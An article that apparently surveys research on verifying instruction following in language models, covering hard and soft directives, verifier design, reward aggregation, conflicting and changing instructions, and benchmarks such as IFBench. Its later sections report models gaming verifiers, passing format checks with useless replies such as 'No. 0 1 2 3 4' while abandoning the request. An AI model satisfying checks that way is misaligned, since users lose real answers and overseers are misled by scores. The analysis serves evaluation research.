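About 77.7% of the directives in VerInstruct, the training set of about 22,000 prompts that accompanies *VerIF*, are soft. To build the set, a language model read existing answers and wrote conditions that they already met, such as a particular style. A script then added length limits based on each answer's length. The soft share therefore reflects what a model notices in finished answers, which may differ from what users ask for. *VerIF* also counts every directive as soft unless it concerns length, format or keywords, which raises the share.

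Weng and colleagues approached the same prompts from the other side. They had a language model extract every directive that code could check from 4,999 of them, and it found 8,887, or 1.78 per prompt. VerInstruct prompts average 6.2 directives, so if this sample is typical, code can check about 29% of them, somewhat more than the 22% that *VerIF* counts as hard. Most of the extracted directives are simple:

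| What the program checks | Share of extracted directives |
|---|---:|
| A required word or phrase | 31.5% |
| The number of paragraphs | 22.0% |
| How the response begins | 18.1% |
| A forbidden word or phrase | 8.1% |
| The number of words | 7.4% |
| Everything else | 13.0% |

Ren and colleagues had GPT-4o add directives to 3,000 requests. In the version of their data with five directives per prompt, 8,101 of 13,095 directives (62%) are soft. They used 25 soft types and 23 hard ones, so the soft share would have been 52% if GPT-4o had used every type equally often. It is higher because GPT-4o used the soft types more often, on average, than the hard ones. Neither percentage measures how often users write soft directives.

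Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, studied coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands to complete programming tasks. They built a library of 642 rules from a survey of instruction files in public software projects, filling gaps with suggestions from language models. Their tests produced 37,616 pass or fail verdicts on 256 of these rules. Code alone decided 13.3% of the verdicts, an LLM judge decided 68.5%, and a combination of the two decided 18.2%. The percentages count verdicts rather than rules, so a rule that applies in many tasks counts many times. Huang and colleagues also chose their tasks partly to separate strong models from weak ones. Still, code alone decided few verdicts even in programming, where much of the output has a strict format.

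About 60% to 87% of the directives in these collections need a semantic check, if the Harness-IF verdicts that combined code with a judge count as semantic. Researchers and language models wrote or selected these directives, and none of the collections is a random sample of what people type into chatbots. Requests for a palindrome may be rarer among real users than in IFBench, and requests for "something a bit warmer" may be more common than in any of these datasets.

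Using a model to judge these directives widens coverage but makes the verdicts less consistent. Huang and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 4.7, judge a sample of the cases that GPT-5.2 had already judged. The two models agreed on 62.1% of the 116 cases where both gave a clear verdict. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.163.

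### Bringing more directives within reach of code

The border between hard and soft directives can move. For example, IFEval did not include ratios of statements to questions, but IFBench has a verifier for them. Two systems from 2026 use language models to write verifiers, in an attempt to move the border further.

Su and colleagues built NSVIF, a *neuro-symbolic* verifier, which means that it combines a language model with formal logic. It works in three steps:

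1. A language model lists the directives in the prompt and writes a logical formula that joins them with connectives such as "and", "or" and "if".
2. For each directive, the model decides whether code can check it. If so, the model writes a Python program. If not, it writes a question for an LLM judge.
3. The programs and the judge give their verdicts, and a logic solver called Z3 works out whether the formula as a whole is true.

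For the parent's prompt, Python would check the length and the keyword, and a judge would assess the tone. Z3 would then combine these results with the conditional directive about urgent care.

On the benchmark of 820 responses, NSVIF with GPT-4.1 reached an *F1 score* of 94.8%, against 69.1% for GPT-4.1 as an ordinary judge. F1 is high only when a verifier accepts most of the good responses and few of the bad ones. A version that kept the formula but sent every directive to the model scored 84.0%, so much of the gain came from using code for the counting. NSVIF still has the model judge soft directives, but it separates them from hard ones so that the model answers one narrow question at a time. The benchmark also favours this approach, since its only semantic directives are about tone and topic. Su and colleagues chose these as the least subjective and left out qualities such as clarity.

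Many of the system's remaining mistakes come from the model it still depends on. It accepted 23 bad responses because GPT-4.1 changed the text while copying it into the checking program, and the altered copy met the instruction. It rejected 18 good responses, 12 of them because the judge was wrong about a semantic directive.

Deciding whether code can check a directive requires understanding what the directive means, and weaker models are bad at this. GPT-4o-mini misclassified at least one directive in 508 of the 820 prompts. For example, it treated topics as something code could check and wrote programs that searched the text for the word "education". NSVIF scored 37.3% with this model, well below the 66.6% GPT-4o-mini scored as an ordinary judge. Weng and colleagues guard against this error by allowing code only for a fixed list of directive types, such as counts, required strings and punctuation,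 and leaving everything else to judges.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, learn verifiers from examples. Their method starts with model outputs that already have a correct or incorrect label. A language model writes several small sets of Python checks, and the method then improves them over 20 rounds. In each round it selects a promising set and shows the model some of the outputs that the set misjudged. The model diagnoses the errors and proposes up to three revised sets. The method selects the set with the highest value of

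$$\text{F1} + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log(1+T)}{1+t}} - \beta m + \gamma f$$

where *T* is the number of selections so far, *t* is how often the method has already selected this set, and *m* is the number of checks in it. The term *f* is 1 if the set judges more than half of the correct outputs and more than half of the incorrect ones rightly, and 0 otherwise. The weights α, β and γ therefore reward sets that have had little attention, keep them small, and discourage sets that accept or reject nearly everything.

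On IFBench, the F1 score of the checks written by Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 29.4 to 81.5. With four other models, the final scores were between 39.5 and 59.1. Gemini's checks also scored 79.5 on responses from a model that had not supplied any of the examples, though the prompts were the same. These results are good evidence that a search can recover useful checks for hard directives, but they are little evidence about soft ones, because every directive in IFBench already has an exact verifier.

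Some of the learned checks that deal with meaning are just lists of phrases. In one benchmark, models use software tools for tasks such as finding flights and hotels. One of the learned checks is supposed to reject outputs in which the model gave up, and it does so by searching the final message for phrases such as "unable to find" and "technical issue". It would reject "I was unable to find anything cheaper, so I booked the 9 a.m. flight" and accept "Sorry, no luck". The check can still be accurate on the collected outputs if models that give up usually use the listed phrases, but it has the same two weaknesses as the list of alarming words.

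The method can also handle meaning more flexibly by having a language model extract named facts from the prompt and the response for the Python program to use. For the parent's urgent-care directive, the model might extract the baby's age in weeks and the first advice in the reply. Python could then check whether the age is below 13 weeks and, if so, whether the first advice is to seek urgent care. This makes the comparison repeatable and easy to inspect, but the model still has to classify "take her to A&E tonight" as urgent care.

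This helps more when Python has more of the directive left to check after the model extracts the facts. In the urgent-care example, Python still has to apply a condition. To check for a calm tone, the model would have to extract something like the number of frightening sentences, and Python would only confirm that the number is zero.

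## Requirements that arise from the prompt as a whole

Even if a developer could perfectly verify every directive, including one about a calm tone, they would still have to combine the results into one score for the response. Averaging the results can hide how often responses break at least one directive. Multiplying them solves that problem because a single failure makes the score 0, but the score still doesn't account for the request itself or how the parts of the prompt affect one another.

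### Average and joint success

Suppose a prompt has five directives and a model meets each of them 90% of the time, independently of the others. The average reward is 0.90, but the probability that a response meets all five is only

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

About four responses in ten therefore break at least one directive. With ten directives, the average success rate per directive is still 0.90, but the share of responses that follow all ten falls to 0.35.

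Real failures are rarely independent. If each of the five directives is broken in 10% of responses, the share of responses that follow all five could be anywhere from 50%, if no response breaks more than one, to 90%, if the same responses break all five. The average reward is the same in both cases.

*ComplexIF* counts a task as passed only if every verdict on it is a pass. Across 14 models, the average pass rate on tasks with format directives was 33.4% with one directive, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. The share of individual directives that the models met stayed between 33.4% and 40.1%, so extra directives gave the models more chances to fail but did not make the other directives harder. If success on each directive were independent, the pass rate with three directives would be at most 6%, about half the actual rate. Part of the difference probably comes from averaging over strong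 and weak models, because a strong model tends to succeed on several directives at once.

Performance on directives about meaning declines in the same way, though from a much higher starting point. The models met 90.6% of these directives individually but passed only 28.3% of the tasks that had 15 to 20 of them.

### Partial credit and all-or-nothing rewards

Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) point out in *MDP-GRPO* that a response that breaks even one directive is often unusable, for example when a legal template requires a fixed format. They still train their models on the fraction of directives met, as Yoon and colleagues do.

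If the reward is the fraction of directives met, models that behave very differently can get the same average reward. Suppose one model always meets the same four of five directives and never the fifth, while another meets all five in 80% of its responses and none in the rest. Both average 0.8. An all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 only if every verifier passes, would average 0 for the first model and 0.8 for the second.

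The drawback is that a weak model may almost never earn the all-or-nothing reward. If it meets each of five directives half the time, independently, only one response in 32 passes. In a group of eight responses, the probability that none passes is

$$\left(\tfrac{31}{32}\right)^8 \approx 0.78$$

Such a tie gives GRPO no learning signal. With partial credit, all eight rewards would tie in only about one in 5,500 groups. Ties under all-or-nothing rewards also become rarer as the model improves. When it follows each directive 90% of the time, fewer than 2% of groups have eight equal all-or-nothing rewards.

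Rewards tie again when every response to a prompt passes. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a model on IFTrain with an all-or-nothing reward and then on mathematics with a pass-or-fail reward. During the first 20 steps of the mathematics training, the share of prompts with both passing and failing responses fell from 33.6% to 1.6%. The remaining prompts were split about evenly between those with only failing responses and those with only passing ones.

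Partial credit can also produce ties, for example when all eight responses meet four of five directives. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues make ties rarer by varying how randomly the model samples its responses. They also compare each reward with a fixed value of 0.5, as well as with the rest of the group:

$$\delta_i = 2\sqrt{n}\,(r_i - 0.5)$$

Here *n* is the number of directives. A response that meets four of five directives gets a δ of about 1.34 even if every response in its group scores the same. The full method, which also limits the size of each update, improved all-directive success by up to 5.0% over ordinary GRPO on the small model Llama-3.2-3B.

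All-or-nothing rewards can still work better in practice, as Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found for prompts with many criteria graded by a judge.

### What the product leaves out

"Doctor, doctor." earns full marks from the parent's two verifiers whether a developer averages or multiplies their verdicts. A formula for prompt-level consistency would need more terms:

$$\text{consistent}(x, c, y) = a(x, c, y)\prod_{i \in F(x, c)} s_i(x, y_i)$$

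The term *a* is 1 if the response deals with the request as the prompt requires, and 0 otherwise. *F* is the set of directives in force, *y*ᵢ is the part of the response that directive *i* governs, and *s*ᵢ is 1 if that part meets the directive and 0 otherwise. The ordinary product of verifiers omits *a* and treats every listed directive as in force. Reflection adds something close to *a* in its single-turn training, where a judge must also find that the response addressed the request. *F* and *y*ᵢ depend on relations within the prompt that a verifier for one directive does not represent.

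### Conditions

The parent wants the reply to mention urgent care first if the baby is under three months. A program could require the phrase "urgent care" in the first sentence, which is roughly right for an eight-week-old. But if another parent reuses the same directives for an eight-month-old, the condition is false, and the program would reject a good reply that begins with fluids and rest.

A developer could instead write the rule as a logical "if", which is true whenever its condition is false. The program would then accept the reply about fluids, but it would also accept one that sends the eight-month-old straight to urgent care, which the parent asked for only for younger babies. To catch both mistakes, the checker needs the baby's age and a judgment about whether urgent care would be appropriate anyway.

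Code can check conditions exactly when a program defines them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LogicIF*, built 426 instructions in this way:

1. They took solutions to difficult programming problems, full of conditions and loops, and replaced the names in the code with generic ones.
2. They added counters to record steps such as how often a condition was true.
3. A language model described each program in plain language.
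4. Other models followed the description by hand, without seeing or writing code, and had to report the same outputs and counter values as the real program.

Most of the 21 models tested followed fewer than 60% of the instructions correctly. The best, GPT-5, followed 91% of the easy ones and 74% of the hard ones. The conditions in these tasks concern numbers and lists, and the request is only to follow the procedure. No such program can supply the right answer for "if I sound frightened, start by reassuring me", because the condition depends on how the user sounds.

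### Scope within the response

Each directive also has a scope, the part of the response it governs. IFEval's ban on commas covers the "entire response". Its directive to repeat the request needs a note in brackets saying that the request does not include the directive itself. IFBench has verifiers for narrower scopes, such as a keyword that must appear in a particular sentence. A program can check these because it can find the right place by counting. To check a rule such as "no brand names in the part about medicine", the program would first have to recognise which part is about medicine.

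A mistake about scope can make two compatible directives look incompatible. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) tested directives alone and in pairs. When given each directive alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always followed "exactly five bullets" and always followed a directive to include a section of assumptions with at least two items. It never passed both together, probably because it wrote five bullets for the main answer and more for the assumptions, while the verifier counted them all. Those responses might still have satisfied a user who wanted five bullets of advice.

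### Conflict

A reply can have five paragraphs and fewer than 20 words, although Zhou and colleagues give these two directives as an example of conflict. Five paragraphs of three words each total only 15 words. If the prompt were "write an essay", both verifiers would pass such a reply even though it would not be an essay. The same directives would suit a request for five warning signs of dehydration, one per paragraph.

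The dictionary of contradictory directives that Pyatkin and colleagues used for their training data can miss several kinds of conflict if it lists only pairs:

- Three directives can conflict even if every two of them are compatible. "Exactly five bullets", "at least twelve words per bullet" and "at most 50 words" cannot all hold, because the bullets alone need 60 words.
- Some conflicts depend on the numbers. A minimum of 50 words fits with a maximum of 100, but a minimum of 100 does not fit with a maximum of 50. A dictionary of directive types must either forbid both combinations or allow both.
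- A directive can conflict with the request. A ban on the word "fever" is harmless in a poem about the sea but awkward in an answer to the parent.

*ComplexIF* uses a more general test. A strong model writes up to eight responses to each task, and the task stays in the benchmark only if at least one response meets every directive. This removes tasks with three-way conflicts or impossible numbers that a dictionary would miss. It can also remove tasks that are difficult but possible. For the format directives, the test does not check whether the successful response answered the request, so it may keep a task that a model can pass only by abandoning the topic.

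### What happens as directives accumulate

Anand and Chattaraj wrote 24 directives about format, length, wording, structure, reasoning and content, and used the 22 that code could check. They drew 30 random stacks of each size from 1 to 20 directives and attached each stack to ten requests for advice. The table shows the *follow rate*, the average share of directives that a response met.

| Directives in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
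|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 96.4% | 95.9% | 96.4% |
| 5 | 82.7% | 82.3% | 84.5% |
| 16 | 62.1% | 53.5% | 25.9% |
| 20 | 60.4% | 43.3% | 20.0% |

The follow rate gives partial credit, so it overstates how often a response met the whole stack. Anand and Chattaraj kept impossible stacks, arguing that nobody screens real prompts either. They list 15 pairs of directives that no response can satisfy, such as writing at most 50 words and at least 150. Nine of the pairs require valid JSON, a data format that software can read. A JSON response cannot also contain a bulleted list or a section heading in the ordinary text format.

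The listed impossible pairs limit how many directives a response can follow. A response must break at least four of the 22 directives to avoid every impossible pair. A stack of 20 omits only two, so no response can follow the whole stack, and true joint success at 20 directives is zero for every model, although the follow rates run from 20% to 60%. At best, a response can follow between 80% and 90% of the stack, depending on which two directives are missing. Even the best model falls well short of that limit, so impossible pairs explain only part of the decline.

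Models also failed pairs of directives that they could have satisfied. For Sonnet, 26 of the 216 possible pairs (12%) failed significantly more often than its results on the individual directives would predict. This percentage is rough because it falls outside the paper's confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6%. Conflicts between paired directives cannot explain why GPT-5-mini declined most, since it had only 23 such pairs, the fewest of the three models. Anand and Chattaraj attribute its decline to the number of directives.

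A single choice of format can affect several verdicts. GPT-5-mini answered a prompt containing eight directives with valid JSON. The response passed four checks but failed those for a summary line, a short title, an assumptions section and lower-case text. Anand and Chattaraj write that JSON made the four failed directives impossible to meet, but their list of impossible pairs includes only the summary line and the assumptions section. JSON can be entirely lower case, so the model could have met at least one more directive.

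The decline also appeared on mathematics and programming problems, but the models ranked differently. With 20 directives on programming tasks, GPT-5-mini scored 44.3%, almost the same as Sonnet's 44.7%, and Gemini came last with 34.4%.

### Priority

When two directives conflict, the right response depends on which matters more. According to the list of impossible pairs, a JSON response can meet at most 12 of Anand and Chattaraj's 22 directives, while one that ignores the JSON rule can meet 18. A reward that averages the verdicts therefore favours abandoning JSON, which would be the wrong choice if the response goes to a program that fails on any other format.

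The reward formula by Pyatkin and colleagues would let a developer give JSON a larger weight. To favour JSON in this prompt, that weight would have to be more than seven times the weight of each of the other directives. A smaller weight would be enough in a prompt with fewer conflicting directives. The right weights depend on the prompt, so somebody has to understand the prompt to choose them.

Priority can also depend on who gave an instruction. Many chatbots receive a *system message*, in which the developer of an application sets rules before the user writes anything. If the system message requires English and the user asks for French, two equally weighted language verifiers give a response in either language a reward of 0.5. In *SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), 549 of the 2,500 user messages contradict the system message, and the model is supposed to follow the system message.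 GPT-4o satisfied all the relevant rules in 71.4% of these cases, compared with 77.8% when the two agreed. Human annotators had written a checklist of correct behaviour for every user message, so they had settled which message took priority before a judge graded the response.

Anand and Chattaraj tried stating the priorities in the prompt by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each stack of directives. Sonnet grouped similar directives, merged overlapping ones and added a note about which to prefer in a conflict. For stacks of 8 to 20 directives, this raised GPT-5-mini's follow rate by 11.0 points and Gemini's by 3.3, but did not reliably change Sonnet's. Sonnet chose the priorities itself and the verifiers weighted every directive equally, so the improvement does not show that the rewritten prompts matched what users wanted.

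### When a directive works against the request

Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear more than once. An ordinary recipe names each ingredient in a list and again in the steps, so it breaks the rule. But a short recipe can follow it:

> Whisk yolks with sugar, fold in mascarpone, dip ladyfingers into espresso, layer, dust cocoa, chill overnight.

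This outline is usable, though it gives no quantities. "Tiramisu tastes wonderful" also passes the verifier but doesn't help the cook. The directive makes a good answer harder to write, but some answers are still better than others.

Pyatkin and colleagues report that many models prioritize the recipe, while models trained with IF-RLVR tend to prioritize the directive. The right priority depends on what the user wants. Someone playing a word game cares about the repetition rule, while someone with guests arriving may prefer a full recipe with a note that it repeats "sugar". A grader also has to decide what standard to apply, because the outline above is poor compared with an ordinary recipe but may be close to the best that the rule allows.

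Some prompts include an instruction not to answer the request. IFTrain has a directive to repeat the request but "not answer the actual request". If the parent's question came with this directive, the correct response would be the question itself, with no advice about the fever. Another IFTrain version requires several copies. IFBench includes the directive "Only output this sentence here, ignore all other requests."

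A judge that checked only whether the response answered the parent's question would wrongly reject a correct copy. The term *a* in the consistency formula therefore depends on the directives as well as the request. A directive to copy also conflicts with most others, because an exact copy leaves no room for a new keyword or a different length. *ComplexIF* marks six directives by hand because each requires the response to contain nothing else, and never combines them with other directives.

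### Instructions that change during a conversation

In a conversation, the directives in force can change with every message. *SysBench* measures how well models follow a system message over five user messages. In its 2024 results, GPT-4o satisfied 87.1% of the individual rules, but it satisfied every relevant rule in only 76.4% of its replies. The score fell again when it required consistency across several replies. On average, GPT-4o completed 54.4% of a conversation before its first failure.

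A longer conversation does not always, by itself, make models worse at following directives. In *ComplexIF*, over conversations of four to ten user messages, models followed directives from the first message as often as those from the last. Every directive in that benchmark applies until the end of the conversation, so models never have to determine whether an earlier one still applies.

Yang's *When Instructions Change* (2026) studies conversations in which users replace, cancel and suspend instructions. A record for each instruction stores its source, how long it applies, any condition, and whether it is active. Cancelling a rule differs from making an exception "just this once" because the rule should return after the exception. Yang distinguishes *omission*, which is breaking an instruction that is still in force, from *residue*, which is continuing to follow one that has lapsed.

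Suppose the parent later writes, "You can stop using the word 'doctor' now." If the next reply still uses the word twice, it may pass every verifier for the active instructions, because those verifiers only detect failures to follow them. It is also hard to measure whether a reply is still following a lapsed instruction. After a user cancels a ban on the first person, a reply may leave out "I" simply because the content didn't require it. Yang therefore excludes lapsed instructions that only forbid something, which make up 37.8% of all lapsed instructions in the data. The score for a response is the average for its active instructions minus 0.2 times the share of the remaining lapsed instructions that it still follows.

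Yang trained three Qwen3 models to list the current state of every instruction before answering. The reward included a similar penalty for residue. On a benchmark whose conversations add and replace directives, the share of replies that met every directive fell by 15.9 to 32.5 points over 30 turns for the original models and by at most 3.0 points for the trained models. The training also used example responses and rewards for correct lists, so the comparison does not show how much the penalty contributed.

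Reflection built a training environment for similar changes while developing Beam, a language model with 501 billion parameters. The environment covers four behaviours:

- keeping to a standing instruction over several messages;
- applying a conditional instruction only when its condition holds;
- combining a rule for the whole conversation with a requirement for one reply;
- replacing an earlier instruction with a new one.

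Reflection starts from real chatbot prompts and plans when a simulated user will introduce, activate or revise an instruction in each conversation. It then checks that the instructions can all be satisfied and are consistent with the user's request. Each finished conversation comes with a list of the instructions active at the end. During reinforcement learning, Beam receives the stored conversation and writes only the final reply. A judge receives the active instructions and just enough context to evaluate them, and the reward is 1 only if the reply meets every instruction.

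The list already shows which instructions are still in force, which makes the judge's task easier, but any error in the list becomes an error in the reward. The reward also detects residue from a replaced instruction only when following that instruction breaks a new one. If a user replaces French with English, a French reply fails, but if the user replaces "mention a doctor" with "mention a nurse", a reply that mentions both can still earn full marks.

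## High scores for responses that do not answer

In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues tested whether leading models pass verifiers with answers that are of little use. They ran the models on IFBench and gave them two scores. *Constraint satisfaction* is IFBench's usual prompt-level loose accuracy. For *response quality*, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each rated every response from 1 to 10 as an answer to the request, and the score is the average of their ratings.

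Models with higher constraint satisfaction tended to have lower response quality. To check whether these models were simply worse at answering questions, Yoon and colleagues also gave each model the same requests without the directives, and all the models got high ratings. Adding the directives lowered the ratings, with the largest drops among the models with the highest constraint satisfaction.

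### Exactly five numbers

One directive required exactly five numbers in the response. Without it, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, gave a substantive explanation that the judges rated 9.33. When the directive was added, the model responded only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The judges rated this 2.00, but IFBench counts it as a full success.

The verifier only has to count the numbers in the text and compare the total with five. It does not check "No.", the only part of the response that could be an answer, so "Yes. 0 1 2 3 4" would also have passed.

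The model could have followed the directive and kept its explanation. If the verifier counts only numerals, the model could have spelled out any numbers in the explanation and put the same five digits at the end. The digits would look odd, but the user would still have an answer.

### Who relies on the score

Yoon and colleagues write that several technical reports on frontier models use only IFBench's constraint satisfaction to measure instruction following. Liquid AI's *IFBench* page also publishes only the prompt-level pass rate. The best-known user of IFBench is Artificial Analysis, which added it in August 2025 to its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks.

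In May 2026, Ai2 argued for the value of IFBench, citing comments from Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis. Jackson said that developers care about how well models follow instructions, but many other benchmarks test this only indirectly, for example by requiring a specific output template. Ai2 added that although each directive may seem arbitrary, users often ask for several things at once. Jackson also said that most benchmarks in the index stop separating models after about six months, but IFBench had not.

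Ai2 also pointed out that IFBench ranks models differently from the overall index. Grok 4.20 had the top score, 82.9%, while the leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, even though Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of the index. This suggests that IFBench measures something the other benchmarks miss, but doesn't show what. A model can score low because it is bad at following directives, or because it favours the request when a directive interferes with it.

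Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from the index "due to saturation", because it no longer separated frontier models well enough. The announcement did not mention the quality of the responses. Artificial Analysis still runs IFBench on new models, and in November 2026 it listed the test among the evaluations that do not count towards the index. The top score on its *IFBench Benchmark* page was then 83.3%. That score measures only whether responses satisfied the constraints, so readers who look it up still cannot tell whether the model answered the requests.

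### The cost of the directive itself

The quality ratings are also a problem because the judges rate each response as an answer to the request, and some directives interfere with answering it. The ban on repeating any word makes a good tiramisu recipe harder to write. The directive to output a given sentence and ignore all other requests makes a good answer impossible, so even a response that follows it correctly should get a very low rating.

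This also distorts the comparison between models, because a model that ignores a difficult directive is free to write a better answer. Suppose a model passes on a share *s* of prompts, and its passing and failing responses have average ratings of *Q*ₚ and *Q*_f. Its overall quality is

$$Q = s\,Q_p + (1-s)\,Q_f$$

Suppose two models each have an average quality score of 7 when they pass the instruction checks and 9 when they fail. The model that passes half the time averages 8.0 overall, and the one that passes 80% of the time averages 7.4. The second model looks worse, although it handles the directives just as well and follows them more often. A fairer test would compare the two models' responses only on prompts where both pass.

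The loss on a single prompt has two parts. Let *q*₀ be the rating of the model's answer without the directive, *q* the rating of its passing response, and *q*\* the best rating that any passing response could get. Then

$$q_0 - q = (q_0 - q^*) + (q^* - q)$$

The first bracket is the unavoidable loss from the directive, and the second is the avoidable loss, which is large when the model takes a shortcut. Yoon and colleagues compared responses with and without the directive, which measures only the sum of the two.

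Nobody can measure *q*\* directly, but it is at least as high as the rating of any passing response. If someone edited DeepSeek's explanation to include exactly five numerals and the judges rated the edited version 8, at most 1.33 of the 7.33 lost points would have been unavoidable.

The 8 is invented, but Yoon and colleagues give a real example with two responses to the code-explanation prompt. The answer "config" got a rating of 1, while an ordinary explanation, which the model wrote before training on verifiers, got 7. Both responses passed, so the directive cannot explain the six-point difference.

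### Measuring the avoidable part

One way to find a good passing response is to have the model answer first and then adapt the answer. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added simple bans, such as on commas or the word "the", to 40 requests for explanations, advice and comparisons. They tested seven models, most of them small and all from earlier generations. The models' comprehensiveness ratings fell by between 17% and 48%, although they obeyed most of the bans more than 90% of the time.

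For ten of the requests, three models also wrote an answer without the ban and then rewrote it to comply. The table shows the length of the final answers as a share of the unrestricted ones, averaged over the bans on commas and "the".

| Model | Ban in the original prompt | Answer first, then rewrite |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13% | 59% |

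Llama and Mistral could therefore have avoided most of the shortening, provided that their rewritten answers still obeyed the bans. But length is only a rough guide to quality, and the instruction to rewrite, unlike the original prompt, also told the models to stay comprehensive. The result is less clear for Qwen, whose answers without commas kept only 9% of their length in one step and 40% after rewriting, so the ban may have been hard for this model.

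IFBench could support the same comparison. Pyatkin and colleagues included a second mode in which the model sees a request and an answer, then receives the directive and must rewrite the answer to follow it. Rating the passing responses from both modes would show how much quality a model loses by handling the request and the directive at once.

Another approach is to choose directives that should have almost no effect on the quality of an answer. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues told models to skip openers such as "Certainly!" and start with the answer. Qwen's answers shrank from 448 words to 113, and their comprehensiveness rating fell by 40%. A model can leave out "Certainly!" and still give a full answer, although Qwen may have treated the instruction as a request for brevity.

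Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, remove the unavoidable cost by design:

1. They give a model problems in mathematics, programming and question answering, and keep those it solves.
2. From each correct answer they derive five directives that it already meets, about its method, length, style, keywords and structure.
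3. They add these directives to the problem and ask the model to solve it again.

The first answer would still be correct and would meet every directive, except in a few cases where the directives were derived incorrectly. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the 21 models, solved only 91.4% of the problems again, and the weakest solved 64.1%.

The directives caused only some of these failures. Qi and colleagues also reworded the mathematics problems to match the length of the versions with directives, but added no directives. On average, six models solved 94.6% of the reworded problems and 89.4% of those with directives. Qi and colleagues call the effect of rewording negligible, but it was about half of the total loss in accuracy. Some loss was likely after any change to the prompt, because they had selected problems that the model had solved once, and some of those successes were probably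 lucky.

A constraint score would still miss the remaining five-point loss. In another test on mathematics, eight models had to include between 1 and 16 keywords from their own correct answers. They followed the keyword instructions more than 94% of the time on average, but solved only 84% of the problems.

*The Format Tax* (2026) finds that when a required format makes answers less accurate, most of the loss comes from asking for the format in the prompt. Software that blocks invalid output as the model writes adds little to the loss. But the paper also cites work on translating text into formal logic, where such software can improve accuracy by preventing malformed answers.

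Unavoidable trade-offs probably explain some of the drop on IFBench, but they cannot explain "config" and are unlikely to explain "No. 0 1 2 3 4". It is still unknown how much of the drop each of the two causes explains.

### Bias in the judges

Judge bias could also make the ratings wrong. The judges come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each may rate the style of its own developer's models more highly. DeepSeek has no judge on the panel, so this bias could lower its models' ratings relative to their rivals'. But it is a poor explanation for a drop within one model, because the same judges rated the responses with and without the directive, and they gave DeepSeek's unrestricted answer 9.33.

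A preference for long answers is harder to dismiss, because the judges' instructions list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity, and define depth as covering the topic thoroughly. A response can lose points for being short even when the user asked for a short one.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested whether their judges were only penalising short answers. Ten people with scientific or technical training compared 960 pairs of responses without knowing which had been written under a ban. These raters found losses in comprehensiveness of 17% to 47%, slightly larger than the main LLM judge found. Their ratings for coverage, correctness and other aspects of the information fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as their ratings for readability and verbosity.

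In a separate check, GPT-4o listed the factual claims in unrestricted answers and found only about half of them in the restricted ones. When bullet points and other lists were banned, the answers were 89% as long as the unrestricted ones but kept only 58% of the claims, though some of the missing claims may have been unimportant.

Judges can also miss losses in quality. When GPT-4o mini rated each response separately, Llama 3.1 8B lost only 3.5%, but it lost 23.4% when the judge saw the restricted and unrestricted answers side by side. A judge may not notice what a short answer omits until it sees a fuller one. The gap is somewhat exaggerated because the 3.5% averages four qualities, while the 23.4% covers only comprehensiveness. Still, Yoon and colleagues' judges also rated responses separately, so they may have missed moderate losses.

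### When code can check the request too

In programming, a verifier can often check the task itself. A *unit test* runs the submitted code on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. The answer "config" would fail any reasonable unit test, however well it followed the style rules.

*SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combined unit tests with verifiers for 30 directives, such as keeping lines under a certain length or documenting code in a particular format. It added five directives to each of 1,140 practical programming tasks and 1,055 contest problems, and tested 31 models. The tests and the verifiers give separate scores, so code that is well formatted but broken still scores poorly on the tests.

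When the prompt contained all five directives, the share of tasks with working code fell by about 6% on average, relative to the share without directives, though Claude 4 Opus solved slightly more of the practical tasks with them. Following every directive was much harder. The best model did so on only 46.75% of the practical tasks and 40.95% of the contest problems.

When the models wrote the code first and then received the directives one at a time, they followed more of the directives, but the average loss of working solutions on the practical tasks rose from 5.76% to 9.31%. A benchmark with only the style verifiers would have scored this as an improvement.

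To find out which score matters more to users, Zhong and colleagues compared both with ratings from LMArena, a site where people vote on pairs of model responses. Its programming section has more than 800,000 votes. They combined the share of working solutions, *F*, with the share of directives followed, *I*:

$$\text{score} = \alpha I + (1-\alpha)F$$

On practical tasks, the combined score agreed best with the LMArena ratings at α = 0.4 and with LMArena's ranking of the models at α = 0.7. Used alone, the instruction-following score was the better predictor of the ranking on practical tasks, while the score for working code was better on contest problems.

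Zhong and colleagues chose α to give the best match, and setting α to 0 or 1 leaves just one score, so the combination was bound to do at least as well as either score alone. The evidence is that it did clearly better on both sets of tasks. This evidence is about models, not individual responses, because *F* comes from the original tasks and *I* from versions with one directive added. A model could score well on both and still rarely write working code that also follows the directive.

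AutomationBench-AA, which is part of the current Intelligence Index, scores both requirements on the same attempt. Models carry out office tasks in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail and Salesforce, and code inspects the result. A model that breaks a rule gets zero for the task. Otherwise, its score is the percentage of the objectives it completed, so a model that does nothing breaks no rules but still scores zero. This method would be hard to apply to IFBench, because most of its requests are for text, and no simple program can tell whether an explanation answers the request.

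## What models learn when the checks are the reward

Some leading models pass IFBench's verifiers with useless answers. Comparing one model's answers before and after training on verifiers is more informative about the cause than comparing leading models with each other, because those models differ in many ways besides the rewards their developers used. In most before-and-after comparisons, the trained model follows directives better but answers requests worse.

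### Tülu 3 and the flower shop

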